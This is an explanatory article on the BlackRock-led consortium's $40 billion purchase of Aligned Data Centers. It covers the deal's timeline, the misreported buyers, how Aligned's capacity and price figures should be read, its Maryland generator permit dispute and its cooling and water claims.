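# The $40 billion acquisition of Aligned Data Centers by a BlackRock-led consortium

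## The deal, the companies and the dates

On 21 July 2026 three investors, together called the Consortium, completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers, a company in Dallas, Texas, that builds data centres and leases them to technology firms. The buyers were the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), an investment vehicle that pools money for data centres and their power supply; MGX, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi that invests in AI; and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), the infrastructure arm of the American asset manager BlackRock. They bought all of Aligned's equity, the owners' share of the business, from funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie Asset Management and from investors who had invested alongside them. The deal gave Aligned an enterprise value, the worth of the whole business to its owners and lenders together, of about $40 billion. Macquarie Asset Management called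 it the largest data centre sale in the world to date by enterprise value.

The agreement dates from October 2025, when investors were already arguing about whether AI spending had become a bubble. Larry Fink, the chief executive of BlackRock and chairman of AIP, was pushing back on that fear as the news came out (Goldman, 2025, *BlackRock’s $40 billion deal highlights the unstoppable AI data center gold rush*). Sceptics complained that AI companies seemed to be funding one another's purchases and that developers seemed to be building more than tenants would need. How far either complaint applies to Aligned depends on its business and its buyers.

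### How a data centre company earns money

A data centre is a building that supplies computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. The firm that owns the building often owns none of the computers inside. Aligned is a landlord of this kind, renting out cooled halls with a reliable power supply.

Developing a data centre starts with land and electricity. Roberts (2026), in *Can a developer turn data centers’ reputation around?*, pointed out that a little-known developer often buys the site, arranges its power and negotiates with county officials. People who complain about data centres usually have Amazon or Meta in mind. Power can be the hard part, because developers want a connection quickly while utilities plan around equipment that lasts 30 to 40 years. In S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026), the consultant Gordon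 Bell of EY-Parthenon said that a late connection delays both the tenant's chips and the revenue that investors had counted on. Land with power already arranged is therefore worth far more to a developer than the same land without it. Anton Moldan, the Macquarie executive who spoke about the sale, said Aligned's stock of such land was part of what Macquarie had set out to build.

Almost all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, so a data centre has to remove about as much energy as it takes in. Aligned specialises in cooling and has more than 50 patents in the field. In 2024 it launched DeltaFlow, a liquid-cooling system for halls where the computers are packed too densely for its older air-based method to cool them alone.

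Then the developer leases the hall to a tenant, the company that takes the space and power and usually installs its own computers. Leases vary widely in size. ODATA, the Latin American operator that Aligned now owns, offered everything from half a rack (a rack is a cabinet of computers) to an entire data centre for one client, according to the announcement of the purchase agreement (Aligned Data Centers, 2022). The industry calls the shared arrangement colocation and the single-client one build-to-suit. For large leases, landlords generally charge by the kilowatt of power that the tenant reserves, and the rent is due whether or not the machines are busy. Aligned's income therefore depends on tenants honouring their leases. Whether customers pay for the tenants' AI affects Aligned only indirectly, until a lease expires or a tenant fails.

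Aligned leases to hyperscalers, neoclouds and large ordinary businesses. A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. A neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, often by leasing a data hall, filling it with chips and selling computing time to others. For example, the neocloud Sharon AI is taking capacity at the developer GreenSquare's campus in Sydney, as the trade publication DCD reported in *GreenSquare launches first phase of data center campus in Sydney, Australia*.

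Hyperscalers also build their own data centers, but the buildings and the computers inside can still end up with different owners. In November 2026 a Blackstone property trust announced a $5 billion deal for 13 new buildings on two Amazon campuses. The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) described them as powered shells, meaning buildings that have an electricity supply but no fitted-out interior. Dina (2026), in *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres*, put the trust's share at 75% and called the arrangement a sale and leaseback, in which the user of a building sells it and then rents it. The tenants in Aligned's buildings also kept their leases and machines, but in that deal the landlord itself was sold.

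A developer needs power, a committed customer and finance at roughly the same time, since each is hard to get without the others. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) found the same three elements behind a batch of new industry agreements at the end of 2026. Of the three, Macquarie contributed mostly finance to Aligned.

### Aligned under Macquarie

An infrastructure fund collects money from pension funds and other large investors and buys assets that earn a steady income over decades, such as power lines, toll roads or mobile-phone masts. A manager chooses and oversees the assets in return for fees, and most of the profit goes to the investors. Data centres suit these funds because a long lease to a large company provides a similarly steady income. Macquarie Asset Management, a division of the listed Macquarie Group, managed about $588 billion in March 2025 for institutions, governments,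 foundations and individuals. Professional investors in Australia could own a small stake in Aligned through one of its funds, the Macquarie Private Infrastructure Fund (Macquarie Asset Management, 2025).

Aligned began in Texas around 2013, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Aligned Data Centers Bought by AIP, MGX, GIP* (2025). Sverdlik's *Macquarie Backs Data Center Provider Aligned Energy* (2018) places its first data centre in Plano, a suburb of Dallas. The trade press then called the company Aligned Energy. Andrew Schaap, who still runs it, became chief executive in 2017 (DCD, *Macquarie invests in Aligned Energy, becomes joint owner*, 2018).

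Macquarie first invested in April 2018, through its fund Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV. Aligned had two working sites at the time, in Dallas and Phoenix, and a third on the way in Salt Lake City. Macquarie later put the capacity of the two sites at 85 megawatts (MW). Aligned Data Centers' *Aligned Announces New Strategic Investment by Macquarie Infrastructure Partners* (2018) gives 230 MW as the most that Aligned's facilities could deliver. In that announcement, Schaap predicted massive growth from cloud computing, the Internet of Things and big data, but did not mention artificial intelligence. Macquarie originally invested because it expected cloud computing to grow, and the AI boom later added to that growth.

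In 2018 a Macquarie fund bought a stake in Aligned. According to the announcement at the time, it shared control with BlueMountain Capital Management, an American investment manager whose funds already owned the company. *Accelerating the growth of a market-leading data centre platform*, Macquarie's own history of the investment, less precisely describes the purchase as a controlling stake. A second Macquarie fund, Macquarie Infrastructure Partners V, bought a further stake in July 2020, and by December 2022 Macquarie's funds held a majority.

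That December Aligned agreed to buy ODATA, which the investment firm Patria had created in 2015 and which ran data centres in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. The purchase closed on 22 May 2023, and neither side disclosed the price. ODATA kept its name and its chief executive, Ricardo Alário. SDC Capital Partners, a digital infrastructure investor, provided part of the money, and its funds took a minority stake in ODATA, not in Aligned. At closing, Aligned Data Centers (2023) counted more than 40 data centres in the enlarged group "at full buildout", which included some not yet built. The Consortium acquired ODATA with the rest of Aligned in 2026, as the Brazilian trade site TeleSíntese reported in *Consórcio conclui compra da Aligned Data Centers por US$ 40 bilhões* (2026).

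Macquarie says it arranged more than $5 billion of new equity for Aligned's expansion over the eight years, from its own funds and from co-investors. Most of that seems to have come near the end. CommercialSearch's *AI Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers in $40B Deal* reports that a single funding round in January 2025, nine months before Macquarie agreed to sell, brought in $5 billion of equity and more than $7 billion of debt commitments.

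Aligned had 50 campuses at the time of the agreement and 51 at closing. Some of the 51 are still under development. The U.S. campuses are mainly in Northern Virginia, Chicago, Dallas, Ohio, Phoenix and Salt Lake City, and the Latin American ones are mainly in São Paulo, Querétaro and Santiago. In its October 2025 announcement, Macquarie referred to "50 data centers", while Aligned referred to 50 campuses in its own. One campus can hold several buildings, and Macquarie Asset Management (2026) switched to campuses when the sale closed.

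### From the first reports to completion

News of the sale leaked before either side announced it. On 3 October 2025, Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Nears $40 Billion Aligned Data Centers Deal* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that GIP was in advanced talks to buy Aligned, that the deal could value the company at about $40 billion and that an agreement might be days away. MGX, which the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala established, was also in the talks.

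The agreement followed on 15 October. In an announcement that day, the parties said they expected to close in the first half of 2026, subject to regulatory approvals and the usual conditions (Aligned Data Centers, 2025). An agreement like this commits both sides to a sale at a later date. Until then, the seller still owns the company, and authorities in the countries where it operates decide whether to allow the sale.

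Those decisions took months. Brazil, where ODATA does much of its business, approved the purchase in January 2026; BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026) is dated the 13th of that month. S&P Global still called the acquisition "planned" on 12 May. The deal closed on 21 July, three weeks past the first-half target and a little over nine months after the agreement. Neither side explained the delay when it announced the closing.

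Many accounts nevertheless treat the purchase as finished in October 2025. Two days after the agreement, Datamation ran the headline *BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia, and xAI Acquire Aligned Data Centers for $40B* (2025). In *BlackRock’s AI Infrastructure Partnership Hits $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal*, a summary of BlackRock's January 2026 earnings call, the investor site Rallies wrote that the partners had "closed" the acquisition in October, although Brazil did not approve it until that January. Statistics can add to the confusion, because analysts often count a deal in the year it is announced. This pending purchase makes up most of the $45.7 billion that S&P Global reports for private equity investment in American data centres in 2025.

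Macquarie's funds and their co-investors still owned Aligned from October to July, so anything it built, leased or borrowed in those months happened under their ownership. That includes its growth from 50 campuses to 51 and a rise of more than a gigawatt in the capacity it reports as operational or planned.

Schaap stayed on as chief executive after the closing, with his existing management team. The headquarters remained in Dallas, or more precisely in Plano, according to CoStar News' *BlackRock, Nvidia lead AI data center deal valued at $40 billion* (2025). Aligned Data Centers (2026) said in its completion announcement that the new owners would preserve its "operational independence". This is a statement of intent, which the owners could abandon because they hold all the equity. *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026) reported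 the same day that the Consortium had committed a further $5 billion for expansion.

### The named buyers

Datamation's headline contains a second, far more widespread mistake about who bought Aligned. The agreement and completion announcements name only AIP, MGX and GIP as buyers, not Microsoft, Nvidia or Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

From the first day, reputable outlets mistook AIP's backers for the buyers. Reuters' *BlackRock, Nvidia-backed group strikes $40 billion AI data center deal* (2025) describes the buyer as an investor group "including BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia". Reuters' list of recent AI deals, *From OpenAI to Meta, firms channel billions into AI infrastructure* (2025), adds xAI to the group. The Associated Press used much the same wording in *Group Including Nvidia, BlackRock Buying Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Deal* (2025), and CoStar News reported that Nvidia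 and Microsoft were leading the purchase alongside BlackRock. S&P Global repeated the mistake seven months later, in May 2026, when it listed eight buyers, including Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and the state investors of Singapore and Kuwait, but not AIP itself.

Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI are connected to the purchase through AIP, one of the three buyers. Microsoft and Nvidia founded AIP in September 2024 with BlackRock, GIP and MGX, and xAI joined later. But a company can help found and advise an investment vehicle without paying for a large share of what it buys, and the two announcements do not break down who paid what. Saying that Nvidia bought Aligned therefore goes further than the public record, which shows only that Nvidia belongs to a partnership that holds an undisclosed share of the company.

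BlackRock owns one member of the Consortium, GIP, and co-founded another, AIP, which Fink chairs. MGX is both a buyer in its own right and a founder of AIP, where MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, is vice chairman. Accounts differ on which of the three led the purchase. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) describes GIP as the lead, with MGX investing alongside, while Telecom Ramblings names AIP. Since BlackRock is behind both GIP and AIP, "BlackRock-led" is a fair short description of the group.

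## Operational and planned capacity

Data centre companies measure their size in electrical power. Aligned reported more than 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity when the Consortium agreed to buy it in October 2025, and more than 6.4 GW by the closing in July 2026. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Both totals combine operational capacity, the power that finished data centres can supply to computers now, with planned capacity, which Aligned expects to supply later from sites that are under construction or not yet started.

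Planned sites generally earn no rent, so the split between operational and planned capacity matters. The total is also a poor guide to growth. It stays the same when Aligned finishes a planned hall, because that power only moves from planned to operational, but it rises when Aligned adds a new site to its plans, before any construction starts. The increase of about 1.4 GW between the agreement and the closing could therefore have occurred without any new hall opening.

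Sources label these totals differently. REBusinessOnline, a property news site, described the October figure as operational and planned capacity "including assets under development". Latham & Watkins, the seller's lawyers, wrote of capacity "under management and future development" in *Latham Advises Macquarie Asset Management*. On Aligned's website, *The Company Behind the World's Best Data Centers* calls the 5 GW "contracted and available capacity". That phrase refers to whether customers have signed for the capacity, which they can do long before construction starts. Macquarie Asset Management called the 6.4 GW both "operational and planned" and "planned future capacity" on a single page. The second label is probably a mistake, because it would exclude every data centre that Aligned already runs.

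### How much Aligned operates now

No reliable current figure for Aligned's operational capacity is public, and the last clear one is 85 MW, from 2018. When the sale closed, the technology news site BTW Media noted that Aligned had disclosed no increase in operating capacity, and suggested that readers watch for a breakdown into operating, under-construction and planned power.

Lenders and rating agencies often supply capacity figures. In July 2026, for example, the rating agency KBRA (2026) put 12 finished and fully leased data centres belonging to QTS, a rival of Aligned, at a combined 493.5 MW. Aligned issued bonds in the same month, a week after its sale closed. Aligned Data Centers (2026) described the properties backing the bonds as four campuses in three markets with 14 customers, but did not give their power capacity. The four campuses are only a small part of the company.

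Building records are little help in measuring capacity because they give floor areas and costs, not megawatts. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a new 425,500-square-foot Aligned data centre as inspected. That is almost exactly the size of DFW-04, a building in Plano that the neocloud Lambda has agreed to occupy, according to Nelson, in *Aligned Partners With Lambda on $700M Data Center Project in Plano*. The inspection concerned access for disabled people, so although it is good evidence that the building exists, it doesn't show that chips are running there.

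Aligned has broken ground on a 2 GW campus at Shippingport, a former power plant site in Pennsylvania, and on a 540 MW campus in Texas. It is also building a campus at Frederick, Maryland, that could reach 264 MW. If the 6.4 GW includes all three in full, at least about 2.8 GW of it, or 44%, was not yet operating when the sale closed. The share is probably much higher, because Aligned has unfinished buildings at other campuses.

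Most of Aligned's 6.4 GW is probably planned rather than operating, and market totals also support this. The main American data centre markets together held 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, according to a survey by the property firm CBRE, reported in Vincent (2026). Structure Research's *2026 State of Environmental Impact* (2026) estimated that data centres of every kind worldwide could supply about 80 GW to computers in 2025. If all of Aligned's 6.4 GW were operating, it would equal 59% of the American figure and 8% of the world's. The American comparison is loose because Aligned also has sites in Latin America and outside the main U.S. markets.

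### Power for the computers and power for the site

It is also unclear whether the headline figure covers only the power available to the computers or includes the electricity used for cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. The industry calls the power available to the computers the critical load, or critical IT load, and leases usually refer to this number. KBRA, for instance, described one data centre in northern Virginia as able to provide about 80 MW of critical load power to its only tenant. The utility has to supply more than that to cover the other uses.

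Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity used by a whole site divided by the electricity used by its computers. A PUE of 1.0 means that all the electricity goes to the computers. Structure Research put the average for companies that lease out data centres at 1.38 in 2025, down from 1.44 in 2020. At that average, a data centre with a critical load of 100 MW draws about 138 MW from the grid.

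Macquarie described the 85 MW of 2018 as critical capacity, but Aligned's announcements do not specify whether the 6.4 GW is critical load or total site power. At an average PUE, the sites would need about 8.8 GW from the grid if it is critical load, and about 4.6 GW would reach the computers if it is total site power. These figures are approximate because PUE is an annual average, while a utility has to plan for the hottest afternoon, when cooling usually takes the most power.

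### From land to rent

Planned data centre capacity goes through about seven stages before it earns money, though the order can vary. The developer first buys land or pays for an option to buy it later on agreed terms. The capacity may still never be built, because the county may refuse to allow a data centre there or the nearest power lines may turn out to be full.

The developer then asks the local utility for a connection. The utility's engineers work out whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load and, if not, what the utility would have to build. This work can take a long time when many developers apply at once. A developer can also apply in several places for a data centre it will build in only one, so a request is weak evidence that a site will open.

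A signed power agreement is much better evidence because it commits the utility to supply power and the developer to pay for it, but the power may still be years away. The agreement in DCD's *Microsoft signs 20-year power deal with Indiana utility NiSource* (2026) is for a planned data centre and starts only in 2028. The date can slip further if the utility needs a new substation or transmission line first.

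The developer then needs permits, if it has not already obtained them, for land use, the buildings and, where there are diesel generators, air pollution. Residents can object, and an agency can require a longer review. Vincent reported in August 2026 that local approvals now limited where companies can build, as well as power and fibre-optic connections.

Construction can run late or over budget, which concerns lenders. When KBRA rated $14 billion of notes financing a Michigan project unconnected with Aligned, it gave weight to a parent company's guarantee that the buildings would be finished. It also considered an upgrade unlikely before construction ended.

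The site then has to receive power, a step called energising. A finished building can sit unused for months if the utility's substation is late. In February 2025, Aligned's Latin American subsidiary ODATA announced that it had energised a large campus in Querétaro, Mexico, and presented this as a solution to the region's power shortage. The announcement's headline appears in Telecom Ramblings' *Press Releases for aligned-energy*.

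Last, the lease has to start. The tenant may have signed it years earlier, but the hall still needs to be fitted out and the computers installed. At one Aligned property in Plano, a tenant is paying for an estimated $120 million of this work, due to finish at the end of 2026, according to a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Some leases, including those behind the Michigan notes, protect the landlord by fixing the date rent begins. Without such a term, a slow tenant can delay the landlord's income, and a tenant in financial trouble may never move in.

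### Project Caprock and the Calibrant battery

Project Caprock, the 540 MW campus in Texas, is partway through these stages. It covers 313 acres of Hale County, outside Abernathy in the northwest of the state. In its April 2026 announcement, Aligned Data Centers (2026) described six buildings totaling 1.65 million square feet. It expected the first, LBB-01, to enter service in the first quarter of 2027, but gave no dates for the other five.

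The whole campus still counts as planned in December 2026. If the six buildings are of equal size, the first will add about 90 MW of operational capacity and leave 450 MW planned. Aligned is building and paying for the electrical equipment that serves the campus. The announcement does not specify how much power the utility, Xcel Energy, has agreed to supply, or by when, so an outsider cannot tell how certain the plans for the last few buildings are.

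A developer can sometimes get a grid connection sooner by installing its own equipment. On 22 October 2025, a week after the agreement to sell Aligned, the company and the energy firm Calibrant announced an on-site battery project that would "unlock utility power for data centers". Utilities have to plan for the busiest hours of the year, although the grid has spare capacity most of the time. A utility may therefore turn down a new data centre, or make it wait for new lines, because of a shortage that lasts only a few hours at a time.

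A battery on the site can fill that gap. It charges when demand on the grid is low and discharges when demand is high, so the data centre draws less from the grid at those times while its computers keep running. If the utility accepts the arrangement, it can connect the site before it finishes upgrading its lines. If high demand outlasts the battery's charge, the data centre has to cut its power use or find another source.

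A battery of this sort also cannot replace the generators that keep a data centre running through a long power cut, as Aligned itself argued in Maryland.

### The Frederick generators

In Maryland, Aligned lost a project at the permit stage and regained it after the state changed the law. It planned four data centres at Quantum Frederick, a large development on the site of an old aluminium smelter in Frederick County. The campus would normally take its electricity from the grid. For power cuts, Aligned wanted 168 diesel generators of 3 MW each, or 504 MW in all. (An article in Data Center Frontier's *Maryland Reboots Data Center Business with New Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act* gives 160 generators, but the official documents give 168.)

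The generators would have had nearly twice the capacity of the 264 MW campus. Aligned planned them in groups of seven, with six to carry the load and one in reserve. Each group would have provided 21 MW to back up 12 MW of critical computing load. The extra capacity was to cover the spare generator, the cooling system and a safety margin.

Anyone who builds a power plant in Maryland needs a certificate from the Maryland Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, which first holds public hearings and reviews the environmental effects. The commission could exempt plants of up to 70 MW that generate electricity for use on their own site. Aligned applied for this exemption in May 2023. The dispute was over whether the company was proposing 168 small power stations, each well under the limit, or one large station far above it.

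Aligned argued that the generators were electrically independent of one another. It told the commission that, apart from short tests, they would run only if the grid failed completely, and that there had been only six power cuts in the area in three years, four of them shorter than five minutes. It also put the generators' maximum possible emissions at 0.006% of the state's target for cutting greenhouse gases. The commission's technical staff recommended approval, partly because only one or two generators would run at a time for maintenance.

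The opponents included the Sierra Club and the Office of People's Counsel, a state office that represents utility customers. The office replied that the generators were meant to start together in a power cut and were therefore a single 504 MW source. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network compared them with a 400 MW in-state coal plant that had closed in 2018. Another opponent, Nicholas Carrera, objected that the site was "a data center here, not a hospital or a flight control center".

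The commissioners also asked about cleaner alternatives. Aligned answered that it would need 340 MW of solar panels and a 2,606 MWh battery to cover even 48 hours without diesel. It offered instead to buy renewable energy credits to match the electricity the generators produced.

The commission refused the exemption on 2 August 2023 and sent Aligned to the full certificate process, which the company expected to take a year. Aligned asked for a rehearing. On 10 October, the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 90830* (2023) treated the generators as one station and provisionally allowed 70 MW of them. One commissioner dissented and would have allowed none. The compromise was of little use to Aligned because the first phase of the first building alone called for 74 MW, from 24 of the large generators and one smaller one.

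Aligned withdrew from the site that month. In its letter to the commission, Aligned Data Centers (2023) argued that generators that serve only a private owner and have no connection to the grid should not count as generating stations. It also warned that the decision had sent a "perhaps fatal" signal to the data centre industry in Maryland. Governor Wes Moore called the decision disappointing and began working to change the law, according to Conduit Street's *Governor Moore “Disappointed” in PSC Data Center Decision, Working on Legislative Remedy* (2023).

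Moore's administration proposed the Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act, and Aligned wrote to legislators in support of it (Aligned Data Centers' *Support of the Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act of 2024* (2024)). Both houses passed it unanimously, and Moore signed it on 9 May 2024, according to Lightwave's *Maryland passes Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act* (2024). The act exempts emergency generators from the commission's certificate process regardless of how many are installed together, which resolved in Aligned's favor the issue it had earlier lost.

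The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) lists the act's conditions for the exemption. The generators may run only for emergencies and tests. They need an air quality permit and equipment that stops electricity from flowing into the grid, and the site must comply with rules on noise and testing hours. Since December 2025 the owners have also had to report each year when, for how long and why they ran each generator, and the state publishes the reports unless it sees a security risk. The exemption covers only "critical infrastructure", which under the act includes both data centres and hospitals.

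The act took effect on 1 July 2024. That day, Aligned applied to the Maryland Department of the Environment for an air permit for 168 diesel generators of 3 MW each, this time with equipment to reduce their emissions. The department held a public meeting on a draft permit that December (Maryland Department of the Environment, *Response to Comments*). Aligned broke ground in late 2025 and in March 2026 completed the frame of a 72 MW building, the first of four on a 75-acre campus (CommercialSearch, *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion*).

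The new law probably saved Aligned little time at Frederick. It came into force eleven months after the commission's first refusal, and the company had expected the full review to take about a year. Officials had told the commission that the air quality review would be practically the same by either route. The law mainly benefited later projects in Maryland, whose developers no longer have to ask the commission about emergency generators that meet the conditions.

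### Cooling, water and energy

Opponents of data centres often object to their water use, which depends largely on how the buildings are cooled. Aligned uses air or liquid to carry heat away from the chips, and sealed pipes with outdoor fans to remove it from the building.

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow air through the racks, and the warm air passes over coils that transfer its heat to water in pipes. Air carries little heat for its volume, and Aligned Data Centers says its air-cooled system alone can handle at most 50 kilowatts (kW) per rack. The company's DeltaFlow liquid system brings coolant to the racks and is advertised as handling 350 kW per rack and beyond.

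A hybrid hall uses both air and liquid cooling. This is useful even for a single rack, because liquid usually cools the hottest chips while air cools the smaller components around them. Aligned can also put liquid-cooled AI machines into a hall it designed for air cooling, so the building need not become obsolete if tenants' needs change.

Older data centres often cool their water by letting some of it evaporate. S&P Global's *Beneath the Surface* identifies this evaporation as the main way existing data centres consume water. Aligned instead circulates the same water in a closed loop and cools it by blowing outside air over the pipes, as in a car radiator. Aligned says that using this system at Caprock will protect the Ogallala Aquifer, the underground reserve on which the area's farms depend.

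The basic claim is physically sound, since a cooling system that evaporates no water does not have to keep replacing it. Such systems usually use more electricity, because fans and chillers have to remove the heat that evaporation would have removed. Aligned also uses the word "waterless", which is a slight overstatement, because the loop has to be filled and many of the power plants that supply data centres consume water.

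Aligned Data Centers claims in *Powering What's Next, Protecting What Matters* that it uses 190% less water than a legacy data centre, 177% less than a local car wash and 131% less than a local laundromat. These figures are impossible as written, because using 100% less water would mean using none. They may be mislabelled results of a different calculation, but the page does not explain them.

There is little independent data to check these claims against. Structure Research found 33 data centre landlords and nine hyperscalers that had published key environmental figures for 2024, and Aligned is not among them. Macquarie Asset Management also called Aligned's cooling more energy-efficient than traditional systems, but its footnotes cite Aligned. An outsider could test the claim by comparing Aligned's average PUE over a year with the 1.38 average for landlords, but would need Aligned's figure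 to do so. For water, Structure Research's worldwide totals work out at about half a litre per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A closed loop should use far less, which Aligned could show by publishing that figure for each site.

Aligned says that it powers all of its operations with renewable energy, but elsewhere it says that its energy in North America is 100% "renewable-matched". Matching generally means that a company buys enough renewable electricity, or certificates for it, to equal its total use over a period. Its data centres still draw power from the local grid, where gas or coal plants may supply much of the electricity at night or in calm weather.

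### Local opposition in 2026

The objections that residents raised at Frederick in 2023 had become a national issue by 2026. In March of that year, a Gallup survey found that 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their own area. By the summer, the Pew Research Center found that 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January (both results from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 2026).

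In the midterm elections that November, candidates who had campaigned against data centres won in several parts of the country. DCD's *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) credited the issue with helping the Democrats to large gains. Voters had other reasons to choose a party, so the results do not measure how much data centres contributed to those gains. As a result of the elections, more officials with a say over permits and tax breaks have promised to be strict.

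In October 2026, DCD reported that a Virginia state senator had proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on data centre construction. Northern Virginia is one of Aligned's main markets. A halt to new building there would delay any planned capacity that lacked permits, but it would probably not affect operating data halls and might make them more valuable. Local opposition is therefore mainly a risk to the planned part of Aligned's 6.4 GW.

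Developers defend their projects by citing jobs, taxes and investment in the grid. At Caprock, Aligned Data Centers promised thousands of construction jobs over several years, followed by an unspecified number of permanent technical jobs. In its withdrawal letter at Frederick, the company cited a study's figure of 48,000 jobs over 15 years for the whole Quantum Frederick development. Such totals usually include temporary work and jobs at suppliers. A finished data centre needs few staff for its size.

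The tax argument is stronger, because a data centre fills a small area with expensive equipment and adds little demand for schools or roads. Aligned expects Caprock to provide long-term revenue for schools and emergency services, and Abernathy's city manager welcomed the project. A community's gain depends on the incentives the government gives the developer. Maryland, for instance, exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment, including diesel generators like the ones at Frederick. Aligned also expects Caprock to bring $5 billion into the regional economy, but much of the money spent on a data centre usually goes on machinery made elsewhere.

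Aligned says it will protect local customers from any extra cost by paying for Caprock's electrical equipment. Otherwise, other customers would have to share the cost of lines and substations that serve only the campus. But a 540 MW customer may also require new power plants and stronger transmission lines far from the site, and the rates that regulators set for Xcel will determine whether other customers help pay for those.

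## What the $40 billion price measures

The $40 billion in the headlines is Aligned's enterprise value. It covers the whole business, including the part that lenders financed, so it is larger than the sum the Consortium paid the sellers. The formula is:

enterprise value = equity + debt + other investors' claims − cash

Debt is mainly loans and bonds. The other claims are stakes that outsiders hold in parts of the business, such as the minority stake in ODATA that SDC's funds took in 2023, if they still hold it. Cash is subtracted because the buyer also gets the company's cash and could use it to repay debt. Debt minus cash is called net debt.

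A house sale can work in much the same way. If a buyer agrees that a house is worth $500,000 and takes over its $300,000 mortgage, the seller receives $200,000.

Enterprise value is useful for comparing companies because it depends much less than equity does on how they raised their money. Two identical data centres, one mortgaged and one debt-free, have about the same enterprise value but very different equity. But enterprise value does not show how much the buyers spent or the sellers received, and neither side disclosed those sums when it announced the agreement or the closing.

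### The $21 billion equity cheque

*Macquarie exits Aligned Data Centers in $40bn sale to GIP consortium* (2025), from the trade magazine Infrastructure Investor, gives the best public clue to what the buyers spent. It reported, the day after the agreement, that the three buyers "wrote a $21bn equity cheque". An equity cheque is the money buyers put into a purchase themselves rather than borrow.

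If the $21 billion bought all of Aligned's equity and nothing else, the remaining $19 billion or so of enterprise value consists of net debt and other investors' claims. This is an inference from two rounded figures, and there is no published balance sheet to check it against.

The buyers may also have borrowed part of the price. If they added $4 billion of loans to their own $21 billion, for example, the sellers received $25 billion, and Aligned's existing net debt and other claims were $15 billion. If instead $3 billion of the buyers' $21 billion went to repaying Aligned's loans or paying for construction, the sellers received $18 billion and the existing claims were $22 billion.

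Timing adds to the uncertainty. The $21 billion figure dates from October 2025, and Aligned spent the next nine months building, probably with some borrowed money. In many sales, buyers pay less for the shares if the company's debt rises before closing. The parties have not published the terms of this sale.

Aligned's January 2025 funding round included more than $7 billion of debt commitments, which are lenders' promises to lend up to a limit as the borrower needs the money. Even if Aligned had drawn about $7 billion by October, some $12 billion of the $19 billion would have had to come from elsewhere. It had probably drawn less, since Bloomberg's *BlackRock Pursues a Lesser-Known Firm in Biggest Data-Center Buy* (2025) described much of the expansion the round was meant to fund as "still in the works". So either Aligned had large debts from other sources, or the buyers borrowed some of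 the purchase price.

The further $5 billion the Consortium committed at closing is separate from the $40 billion price. The Next Web's *The biggest data-centre deal in history just closed, then got $5bn bigger* (2026) implies in its headline that the money enlarged the deal, but Aligned Data Centers described it as growth capital, which goes to the company, not the sellers. It doesn't immediately change the enterprise value either. If the owners paid in all $5 billion tomorrow, equity and cash would both rise by $5 billion, and the two increases would cancel out in the formula. The enterprise value would rise only as Aligned spent the cash on buildings, and only if those buildings proved to be worth what they cost.

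### Value per megawatt

Investors often compare data centre companies by dividing enterprise value by capacity. When the deal was agreed, $40 billion for 5 GW was $8 million per megawatt. When it closed, the same price for 6.4 GW was $6.25 million per megawatt, or 22% less.

Both capacity totals include planned capacity, so neither figure is the price of a working megawatt. Dividing the price by these totals gives a megawatt that exists only in a site plan the same weight as one in a finished hall with a paying tenant.

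An example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a company owns one finished 100 MW data centre worth $1.5 billion, or $15 million per megawatt. It then pays $20 million for an option on land where it hopes to build another 400 MW. Its enterprise value is now about $1.52 billion and its reported capacity is 500 MW, which gives about $3 million per megawatt, even though the value of the finished data centre hasn't changed.

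Something similar happened to Aligned between October and July, when its capacity figure rose by 1.4 GW but its announced enterprise value did not change, perhaps because the parties had settled it in the original agreement. To keep the ratio at $8 million per megawatt, the value would have had to rise by $11.2 billion. The lower ratio is therefore not evidence that data centres lost value in those months or that the buyers got a better bargain.

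Calculating the price per operational megawatt would require subtracting the value of Aligned's land, power agreements and unfinished buildings from the $40 billion, then dividing the remainder by its operational capacity. Aligned has disclosed neither the value of those assets nor its operational capacity.

The cost of building a data centre is a useful comparison. According to the deal list *Transaction Tracker*, the developers PowerHouse and Hillwood announced a cost of $20 billion for the Joliet Technology Center near Chicago. They plan 24 buildings with a total of 1,800 MW, so the cost is about $11.1 million per megawatt. The entry does not specify what the sum covers, but it probably excludes the tenants' computers, since AI chips usually cost far more than the building that houses them.

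According to the same list, the developer EdgeCore raised $1.5 billion for two data centres in Northern Virginia totalling 200 MW, or $7.5 million per megawatt. Developers normally pay part of the cost from their own money, so the full cost was probably higher than the amount raised. The two entries are roughly consistent. However, the list is not a careful record. It dates the Aligned purchase to 5 May 2026, when the parties neither signed nor closed the deal.

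At Joliet's cost per gigawatt, building 6.4 GW from scratch would require about $71 billion. Most of the 6.4 GW almost certainly does not exist yet, so this comparison does not show that the Consortium's $40 billion price is a bargain.

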